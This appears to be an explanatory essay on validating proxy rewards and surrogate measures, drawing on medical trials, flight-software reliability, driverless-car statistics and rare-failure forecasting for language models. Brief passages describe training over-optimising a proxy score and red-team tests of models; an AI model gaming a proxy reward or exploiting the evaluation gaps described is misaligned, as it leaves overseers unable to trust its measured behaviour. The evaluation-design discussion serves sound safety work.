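# Validating proxy rewards for advanced AI where randomised trials cannot reach the outcome

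## How randomised trials validate a proxy reward, and four obstacles

A proxy reward is a measurable score that developers train or select an AI system to raise, because the outcome they care about is harder to measure. That true outcome might be whether a customer's problem went away, or whether a system avoids a rare and disastrous action. Training can seldom use such outcomes directly because it requires a score for every attempt, quickly and in large numbers. Developers therefore use a substitute, such as a human judge's rating, a second model's grade, a click or a passed test.

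Validating a proxy reward means showing that changes which raise the score also improve the true outcome. It makes sense to do this before training begins. A score that people only consult can be somewhat wrong without doing much harm, but training reinforces anything that raises the score, including behaviour that doesn't help. If training goes on long enough, the true outcome can stop improving or get worse, which is called over-optimisation. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign a change to people or units by chance so that researchers can credit later differences between the groups to the change itself. Companies that run such trials on a product's users call them A/B tests. Medical researchers have long validated proxies, which they usually call surrogates. A surrogate is an early or easy measure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive.

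### Two surrogates in medicine

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, and patients with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. It seemed that drugs that suppressed the beats would therefore prevent deaths. The 2020 methods guide *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, recounts that doctors were giving these drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year before anyone had checked whether they did.

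The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the inference. Its investigators first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned only the patients in whom it had worked to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent), according to the summary of the final analysis in Journal Watch (1991). The risk of death was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators had already stopped both drugs in 1989. A doctor watching individual patients would have had little chance of noticing the added risk, because some people die after heart attacks anyway, and the death of a patient with a steady heartbeat gave no particular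 reason to suspect the drug.

A single trial, CAST, was enough to refute a surrogate, but confirming one takes far more evidence, as bone density shows. Doctors have measured bone mineral density routinely since the 1980s and diagnose osteoporosis by it, yet regulators went on asking drug companies to count fractures. They did so because in a trial of fluoride, density had gone up but fractures had not gone down, as the drug made bone more brittle as well as denser. Counting fractures is expensive, however. According to a history by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, a late-stage osteoporosis trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, often takes three to five years or more, and costs upwards of $500 million.

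SABRE, the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint, set out in 2013 to show that density could replace fractures as the endpoint in such trials. It required no new experiments, since virtually all osteoporosis trials had already recorded density. The main difficulty was obtaining the records, many of which had changed owners through mergers and licensing deals. *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), an announcement by the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR), reports that the team gathered data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients from about 15 companies.

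*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a drug's effect on hip density predicts its effect on fracture risk across placebo-controlled trials. The effect on density at 24 months accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the effect on vertebral fractures, and 71 per cent for all clinical fractures. The vertebral analysis drew on 70,447 participants, but each of its 14 trials contributes only one data point, so the uncertainty is wide, with a 95 per cent interval of 33 to 84 per cent for the vertebral figure. The paper also estimates that a new drug must show a density advantage over placebo of 1.43 percentage points before one can predict fewer vertebral fractures with reasonable confidence, and 2.04 points for all clinical fractures.

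On 19 December 2025, twelve years after the project began, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted its case. The agency's qualification procedure took about seven of those years, and the whole project cost roughly $2 million. The FDA (2025) qualified only one measure, the percentage change in total hip bone density at 24 months, and only for late-stage trials in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, adds that the evidence concerns differences between treatment groups, so it does not establish that a particular woman whose density rises will avoid a fracture. A drug with a new mechanism may also require new evidence.

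### Why correlation across individuals is not enough

A measure can also predict individuals' outcomes well but treatments' effects badly, which is more likely to mislead anyone choosing a proxy. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. But across 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release the immune system against a tumour, the correlation between effects on shrinkage and effects on survival was only 0.57 (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.89). Effects on shrinkage therefore explained about a third of the variation in effects on survival.

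They attribute the gap to causal pathways. The surrogate may not lie on the path from disease to outcome. For example, a fitter patient may both respond to treatment and live longer, without the response prolonging life. The surrogate may also lie on the path but miss other routes by which the treatment works, such as a slow effect on the tumour that an early scan cannot detect. Finally, a drug may have unintended effects. This is the usual suspected explanation for the excess deaths in CAST, although the mechanism was still unknown when the investigators published.

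A decision-maker needs trial-level surrogacy, which means that across many changes, the effect on the proxy, or surrogate, predicts the effect on the true outcome. An older criterion, proposed by Ross Prentice in 1989, applies within a single trial and requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. A surrogate can meet this criterion without predicting effects across trials. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that the two properties are independent with a small construction. Suppose every treatment improves the surrogate by one unit or two, and affects the outcome only through the surrogate. In a random half of the treatments, a better surrogate leads to a better outcome, and in the other half it leads to a worse one. Prentice's condition then holds within every trial, but whatever the size of the surrogate effect, the outcome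 is equally likely to improve or worsen.

In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet still harms patients. In the simplest version, the treatment also does separate damage. If each unit of improvement in the surrogate benefits the patient by *b*, the treatment improves the surrogate by *s* units, and the separate damage is *h*, the net effect is *bs* − *h*, which is negative whenever *h* exceeds *bs*. The paradox can also occur without separate damage. A treatment may improve the surrogate in many patients whose outcomes don't depend on it and worsen it in the few whose outcomes do, so that the surrogate improves on average while the treatment does harm overall.

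*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of work on conditions that would exclude the paradox. It also explains that data from one trial cannot settle the question for individual patients, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. The paper's method therefore scores a surrogate by the worst case that the data allow. Where the data are compatible with hidden harm, the score shrinks towards zero, the value of ignoring the surrogate.

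Even good trial-level evidence holds only for the kind of change the trials tested. *Proxy Praxis* (Institute for Progress, 2025), an overview of surrogates in drug approval, reports that the time until a cancer progresses predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. It also cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking effects on the surrogate to effects on patients.

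### A rule for releasing changes to language-model products

Companies that build products on language models face the same problem each time they change a prompt or swap a model. They score the change on an offline evaluation, a fixed set of tasks often graded by a second language model, and must decide whether a better score justifies releasing it. Teams usually check such an evaluation by testing whether its grader agrees with human graders. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, objects that this agreement is measured on individual outputs, although the team is deciding about a change. He proposes treating each past change as SABRE treated each trial, by pairing its effect on the evaluation with its effect in an A/B test.

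A team can use those pairs to estimate the probability that a new change with only an evaluation score has a true effect of zero or less. The team releases the change if that probability is at or below a chosen limit, say 10 per cent, and drops it if the probability of a positive effect is at or below the same limit. Otherwise, the team runs the A/B test.

The calculation assumes that true effects on the evaluation and on the outcome follow a joint normal distribution across changes. Schultzberg's example is a customer-support agent. The evaluation judges whether sampled replies resolve the ticket correctly, and the true outcome is a resolution with no hand-off to a human and no repeat contact within seven days. Past changes raised the evaluation by 0.5 percentage points on average and the outcome by 0.05. The true effects on the evaluation and the outcome have variances of 4 and 0.09 respectively,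 with an R² of 0.6 between them, and the evaluation has a standard error of 1 point. A new change then shows an observed gain of 3 points on the evaluation.

- The covariance of the two effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465.
- The variance of observed evaluation gains is 4 + 1² = 5, true spread plus noise.
- The expected true effect is 0.05 + (0.465 ÷ 5) × (3 − 0.5) ≈ 0.28 points.
- The remaining variance is 0.09 − 0.465² ÷ 5 ≈ 0.047, a standard deviation of about 0.22.

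The expected effect is thus 1.3 standard deviations above zero, which leaves a 9.6 per cent probability that the change does nothing or does harm. Under the same model, that probability was 43 per cent before the evaluation. Still, 3 points is a large gain for this product, and it only just meets the 10 per cent limit, which requires a gain of at least 2.94 points. Without noise in the evaluation, the same 3-point gain would reduce the risk to about 3.6 per cent. The risk that remains comes from the imperfect link between the two effects, which adding test tasks cannot fix.

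How much testing the rule can save depends on the strength of that link. Below are Schultzberg's figures for a limit of 10 per cent, with everything else in the example held fixed.

| R² between the two effects | Ship above (points) | Shipped | Killed | Still in need of an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

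Even at an R² of 0.9, which would be higher than SABRE's estimates for bone density, more than half of all changes go to a randomised test.

Schultzberg then applied the method to real data from Upworthy, an American media site that tested competing headlines on its readers. After exclusions, including tests from a period when randomisation had failed, he had 183 independent headline changes. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023. The fitted rule required a headline's clarity rating to rise by 134 points before it could ship without an A/B test. This was impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule would have sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

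Measurement noise does not explain such a weak link, because most of the observed variation in both measures was real. The link is probably weak because clarity and clicks are different things, a mismatch Schultzberg chose deliberately to separate precise measurement from useful prediction. The result therefore shows that the rule blocks changes when the evidence is missing, not that evaluations in general fail to predict outcomes. The paper tests only in simulation whether the rule ships the right changes when the evidence looks good, and those results depend on the normality assumption. When one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link, 26 per cent of shipped changes had no benefit or did harm, against a promised limit of 10 per cent.

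Pooling different kinds of changes can also make a proxy look like a good surrogate when it isn't one within any single kind. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change with an R² of zero in each. One class does badly on average on both the proxy and the outcome, and the other does well on both, so pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. Another problem is that a team that ships changes on evaluation scores alone stops collecting outcomes for those changes, so Schultzberg would still send a random share of them to an A/B test as an audit.

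### Four things a trial requires

CAST, SABRE and the support agent all require that someone can run a randomised trial on the true outcome. This is possible only if four conditions hold, and each can fail.

The outcome must occur often enough for a trial to detect a difference between groups. CAST could show that the drugs were harmful because 89 of its 1,498 patients died. Had deaths been a thousand times rarer, the same trial would most likely have ended with no deaths in either group, and the drugs would have looked harmless. Larger samples help up to a point, but a developer who worries that a system might contribute to a catastrophe hopes that the catastrophe never happens.

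Someone must be able to score the outcome. There is little dispute about a death certificate or an X-ray of a broken hip, but a long mathematical proof or a large body of code may be too difficult for the graders to assess. Randomisation does not correct grading errors. If the grader makes the same errors on the old and new versions, the measured effect only shrinks by a constant factor, but errors that differ between versions can reverse its sign. Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise without removing this bias. In Schultzberg's example, a grader that recognises good answers 3 percentage points less often when they are in the new version's style turns a real gain of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points.

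The outcome must also be known before the decision. The FDA estimates that fracture trials take two to five years, which a drug company can plan for, though it is expensive. A team that replaces its model every few months cannot wait that long, because the model it tested would be out of use before the results arrived. Economists have a partial remedy, the surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a forecast of the later outcome.

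Last, the random assignment must be ethically permissible. CAST could give half of its patients a placebo because nobody knew whether the drugs helped. Vilaca and colleagues note that recent osteoporosis trials have compared new drugs with existing ones, because once effective treatments existed, it became hard to justify leaving patients at high risk of fracture on placebo. No ethics committee would approve assigning people to something suspected of causing serious harm with no offsetting benefit.

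Three of these obstacles are familiar in medicine, where the Institute for Progress describes clinical outcomes as often "slow, rare, or ethically difficult to observe". It doesn't mention the fourth, difficulty in scoring the outcome, perhaps because clinical outcomes such as death are usually easy to determine.

All four obstacles are more serious for trial-level surrogacy than for a single trial. SABRE could show that future trials may not need to count fractures only because dozens of earlier trials had counted them. If no trial on the true outcome is possible, no such record exists, and validating the proxy requires substitute evidence. Substitute evidence is any evidence other than a randomised trial on the true outcome. It might come from a simpler task, an earlier measure, a deliberately faulty model or a non-randomised comparison.

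A trial can meet all four conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Randomisation supports only the claim that a change caused a difference in the chosen endpoint. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use the term construct validity for whether a measure means what people take it to mean. They describe a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees will stay, and an employer who reads a low forecast as a lack of diligence, although staying also depends on working conditions and other available jobs. That employer could randomise the system across thousands of vacancies and prove that it lengthens employment without learning anything about diligence. This problem hardly arises with CAST, because nobody disputes that death is the outcome to avoid. It does arise with Upworthy, where clicks served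 as the true outcome and clarity as the proxy, because a reader might well prefer clarity as the true outcome and clicks as the proxy.

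## Flight software and driverless cars: deaths too rare to count in a trial

When an outcome is so rare that it never occurs during a trial, the investigators have to decide how much they can infer from its absence.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failing at every attempt, and the attempts are independent. An attempt can be any unit of exposure, such as a patient treated, an hour flown or a mile driven. The probability of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a record that clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

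- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 750 patients in one arm of a trial had died, the true risk could still be as high as 3/750, or one death in 250 patients. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below *r* takes 3/*r* attempts with no failures, so showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much testing. The 3 rises to about 4.7 if there is one failure and 6.3 if there are two.

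### Flight software

Civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is less extreme than it sounds. It still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail catastrophically. By the rule of three, showing that one of those systems meets the requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running day and night.

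Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a stricter case at NASA, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a good system from one ten times worse. Three failures would be enough, but waiting for them would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

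Developers usually fix faults as they find them, but extrapolating the improvement doesn't remove the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the twenty-third fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In IBM data that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

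A fix can also introduce a new fault. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) therefore recommends conservatively treating a safety-critical program as new after every fix and counting only the failure-free running since then.

### How much of the confidence comes from the test

The rule of three ignores everything the engineers knew before testing. Littlewood and Strigini put that knowledge back with Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. They begin with an observer who considers every failure rate λ equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer's belief about λ has the density *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). The chance of surviving another *t* hours at a given rate is e^(−λ*t*), and averaging this over the observer's belief gives

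P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability of survival is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, and it would need a billion hours of testing without failure to have even odds of running for a billion more. This observer also arrives at the rule of three, being 95 per cent sure that λ is below 3/*t*₀.

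Real engineers know more than this observer, so Littlewood and Strigini also try informed priors, using a family of distributions with two adjustable parameters, *a* and *b*. The chance of surviving another *t* hours becomes [(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ. They then ask what prior an engineer would need to give even odds of surviving a million hours after a test of only 1,000. One such prior has *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837.2. An engineer with that prior would have put the chance at 45.8 per cent before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

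A long record of similar systems, for instance, could justify such a prior, but the safety case would then depend on how well that record was kept and how similar the systems are.

### Why independent versions did not help

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from less reliable parts by duplicating the parts, and software engineers hoped to do the same. Separate teams would write the same program from one specification, and a voter would take the majority answer. Suppose each of three versions fails on one run in a million. A tester could establish that figure in about five weeks at one run per second. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion runs. At that rate of testing, this is roughly one failure in 90 million hours.

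The square in that calculation comes entirely from the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli show that without it, the same three versions could have a joint failure probability anywhere between zero and about one in 100 per hour. The only direct way to find the real figure is to measure how often versions fail together, and a test long enough to do that would be long enough to test the whole system. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours; if failures were independent, joint failures would occur about once in ten billion. A century of testing would most likely produce no joint failures, and the testers could easily take this as proof of independence and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

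Where failures are common enough to count, the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently has predicted joint failures poorly. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs and failed on an average of 7 in 10,000. Joint failures were far more frequent than independence predicts. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard and each version fails on 7 per cent of those and on nothing else. The average failure rate is still 7 in 10,000, but two versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini accept that writing several versions improves reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. A more favourable experiment could not have settled the matter for aircraft, because versions reliable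 enough to fly would have produced no joint failures to analyse.

### What regulators accept instead

Aviation regulators excluded software faults from their one-in-a-billion failure requirement. DO-178, the industry's guidance on airborne software, explained that methods for estimating the probability of software errors were not trustworthy enough to support a numerical requirement. It set out good practice in development, verification and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators still needed the probability of failure to be very low, but had settled for evidence that could not establish this.

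Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the dispute in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and report that some engineers had since justified the DO-178 approach by citing the impossibility of proof. Others rejected probabilities for design faults altogether and wanted better practices. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between practices still requires some idea of how often each lets a dangerous fault through. They see good practice mainly as evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, which differs from evidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours. They also complain that the industry had not collected the data that would show whether its practices worked, such as how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible by then, but the value of those tests depends on the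 quality of the simulator and of the program that decides whether each answer is correct.

British nuclear regulators reduced the reliability they needed from software. Their guidelines did not allow a safety case to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000, and a test of that size is feasible. At the Sizewell B power station, the protection system as a whole needed a failure probability of one in ten million, but the software-based primary system needed only one in 1,000. Separate safety mechanisms have to make up the difference. They could still fail at the same time as the software, but it is easier to argue that a program and a simple device of another kind will fail on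 different occasions than that two programs will.

### Comparing two groups

A randomised trial compares two groups, which takes more data than testing one system against a fixed standard. Suppose a harm strikes one person in a million and a change to a product might halve that risk. Investigators usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. In the standard formula these choices enter as 0.84 and 1.96, the corresponding points on the normal curve. For rare events the number of people in each arm is approximately

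*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

With *p*₁ at one in a million and *p*₂ at half that, *n* is about 47 million people per arm, with about 47 expected cases in one arm and 24 in the other. The trial needs about 70 cases in total however rare the harm is, so halving both risks doubles the sample. A company with a billion users could enrol the 94 million people needed for both arms. But for a harm that strikes one person in a billion, each arm would need 47 billion people.

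The formula applies only if the harm strikes people separately, so that one arm can suffer more of it than the other. If a change to a system caused a catastrophe that struck the whole world, both arms would suffer equally, and the trial would measure no difference between them, however many people it enrolled. The sample size for such a harm is one. A harm that strikes whole cities is an intermediate case, because investigators could randomise cities, but their sample size would then be the number of cities.

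How well a harm can be measured depends on whether it is rare per person or rare per world. A one-in-a-million risk to each of a billion users produces about 1,000 cases, which a company can count and compare. If a single worldwide catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the only direct evidence about that risk beforehand is the time that has passed without one. Ten years without a catastrophe would only lower the upper bound on the risk to 26 per cent a year, even if the system and its use never changed.

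### How many miles a driverless car needs

A trial of driverless cars is possible in principle, because a ride-hailing company could assign each passenger at random to a driverless car or a human driver and count the crashes. Deaths, however, are rare. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, puts the US rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes estimates of how often human drivers in those cities have less severe crashes. Applying the two-arm formula to these rates gives the distance each arm would have to drive to detect a halving of each rate.

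| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles per arm to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 12 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployed | 1.61 | 29 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 224 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 4.3 billion |

Kalra and Paddock considered the easier task of testing the cars alone against the human rate. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the human rate. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour. But even a very safe fleet will eventually be involved in a death. If the fleet's true death rate equalled the human rate, measuring it to within 20 per cent would require 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

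Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400-year estimate silly because nothing limits a fleet to 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would take 14 years. The larger fleet would still have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and 100,000 cars would be on public roads before anyone knew their death rate, a problem that RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already pointed out.

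Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, nearly the 275 million required by the simplest calculation. But that calculation assumes no deaths, and news reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in that period. In San Francisco in January 2025, a vehicle travelling at extreme speed set off a collision that killed one person and injured seven. Waymo told NBC Bay Area that another vehicle had run into the back of one of its cars, which was empty and standing in traffic. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) describes a crash in Tempe in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo and was then hit and killed by another driver, who fled. The company said the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian.

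A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026, after the June cut-off. According to the preliminary police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, an SUV hit a man who had entered the road, and he fell into the next lane, where a Waymo hit him. Waymo said he struck the left rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 miles an hour.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the software caused a death, but the crashes should still be counted because the human rate also includes deaths that were somebody else's fault. With no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million, just above the human rate. With two deaths, the estimate is 0.74 and the upper bound is 2.3. On this evidence, Waymo's death rate could be well below the national human rate or twice as high. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and acknowledges that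 it has driven too few miles to test its death rate.

### What injuries can show about deaths

The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. In Waymo's comparison, its cars had 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, against about 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the 95 per cent interval for that reduction is about 85 to 99 per cent. Crashes with any reported injury were down by 82 per cent, with an interval of about 79 to 85 per cent.

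The company produced these figures about its own product, but other researchers can recalculate them from public crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent American body, made its own comparison over about 50 million earlier miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. There were 76 per cent fewer crashes of this second kind in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

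Deaths may not have fallen by about 95 per cent too, because the software has changed the mix of crashes, and a serious crash may not be as likely to kill someone when Waymo's software is driving as when a human is. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. In both of the fatal crashes before July 2026, somebody ran into the back of a Waymo. Better driving can prevent a car from running a red light, but it does much less to protect a car standing in a queue from being hit from behind at high speed.

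A rough calculation also suggests that the reduction in deaths may well be smaller than the reduction in serious injuries. At the national rate, one would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had cut deaths by 95 per cent, one would expect about 0.15, and the chance of two or more fatal crashes would be about 1 per cent. However, two crashes are very few, and the national rate is a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles. Injuries are a surrogate for deaths here, and nobody has a set of comparisons showing effects on both, as SABRE had for bone density and fractures.

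Waymo also offers evidence from simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful because it concerns deaths directly, but it can't reveal crashes that only a driverless car would have, since the sample consists of crashes that people had.

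### A human benchmark and changing software

No one assigned these miles at random, so the comparison could also be biased by confounders, factors that differ between the two groups and affect crashes. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but lacks the mileage data to adjust for time of day. Human drivers also fail to report about a third of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. Waymo corrects for this in the human rate of any-injury crashes, but not in the rates for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes its own record look slightly worse than it is on those two measures. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, though insurance data suggest that the age of the cars matters little. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92 per cent below those of all human drivers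 and 90 per cent below those of people driving recent models.

Only very strong confounding could account for an 82 per cent reduction in injuries, and the IIHS result makes such confounding less likely. But a comparison with human drivers would be nearly useless for detecting that a new version of the software is 5 per cent worse than the last, because the comparison's uncertainties are larger than that difference. A company would need to run the two versions side by side.

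The mileage total also combines every release that Waymo has run without a driver, so it is weaker evidence for the safety of any single release. Under Littlewood's conservative rule, each software change would reset the count to zero. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. A release that drove 4 million miles a week for eight weeks would cover 32 million miles, and even if nobody died, the upper bound on its death rate would be nearly nine times the national human rate.

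Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Splitting the miles by software release would leave too few in each group. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before each release, and uses the driving record to check whether those reviews work. This is reasonable, but it makes the miles evidence about the reliability of the approval process rather than the safety of the current software.

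Littlewood and Strigini also have a formula for that kind of argument. If a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 good releases, the twenty-first would have about a 4.5 per cent chance of being bad. This assumes that somebody has confirmed that each of the 20 was good. Waymo may be able to do that for injuries, but it has driven too few miles to do it for deaths, even with all its releases combined.

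## Language models in use: forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Language models accumulate exposure far faster than driverless cars. People send them billions of requests a day, so a large developer could randomly assign users to an old or a new model and count the harmful replies. The two-arm formula gives a sample size of about 4.7 million replies per arm to detect a halving of a one-in-100,000 failure rate. That might be a small part of one day's traffic. But the trial requires releasing the new model, which would expose users to the replies that the developer wanted to prevent. Developers therefore try to estimate failure rates before release, usually from a few hundred or a few thousand test prompts. The test score is a proxy for the true outcome, which is the harm that the model causes across all its use.

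### What a clean test shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no harmful replies should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a model gives harmful replies either at a rate *p* or at half that rate. The chance of *n* clean replies in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ at the higher rate and (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ at the lower one. Dividing the two gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a clean test multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate:

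Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Harmless replies to all of them do little to distinguish a model that produces harm once in 1,000 replies from one that does so once in 2,000. That result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44 per cent. AdvBench is more informative about common failures. The same result reduces the odds of a rate of one in 100, compared with one in 200, by a factor of about 14.

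Halving the odds takes roughly 1.39/*p* prompts, which is 1,386 prompts for a one-in-1,000 harm and 138,629 for a one-in-100,000 harm. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean test can halve the odds only for harms with a rate of at least about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion requests a day would produce about 14,000 harmful replies daily.

Halving the odds is also a low standard. A regulator who considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a clean test to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. The same 100,000 prompts can then only test for harms more common than about 9 in 100,000. Comparing *p* with half of *p* affects the limit, but not by much. If the alternative were a model that never fails, 100,000 prompts would be enough to halve the odds at a rate of 0.7 in 100,000 instead of 1.4.

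These figures assume independent prompts, but benchmarks often contain many variations on one template. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to only about 150 independent ones.

Better tests can provide the same evidence with fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. If the campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign reduces the odds of danger ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts do for a one-in-1,000 harm. A failed campaign would provide no evidence either way if the success rate were 90 per cent for both. These percentages are invented, and measuring the real ones requires models already known to be dangerous, such as models with planted faults.

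### Extrapolating from the prompts that come closest to failure

A pass or a fail is also a crude summary of how a model responds to a prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refuses today might produce a harmful reply once in every 1,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They measure the probability for each test prompt and extrapolate how high it will go when users send many more prompts:

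1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each find the share *S* of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative because high scores are rare.
5. For a deployment of *n* prompts, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score: ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.
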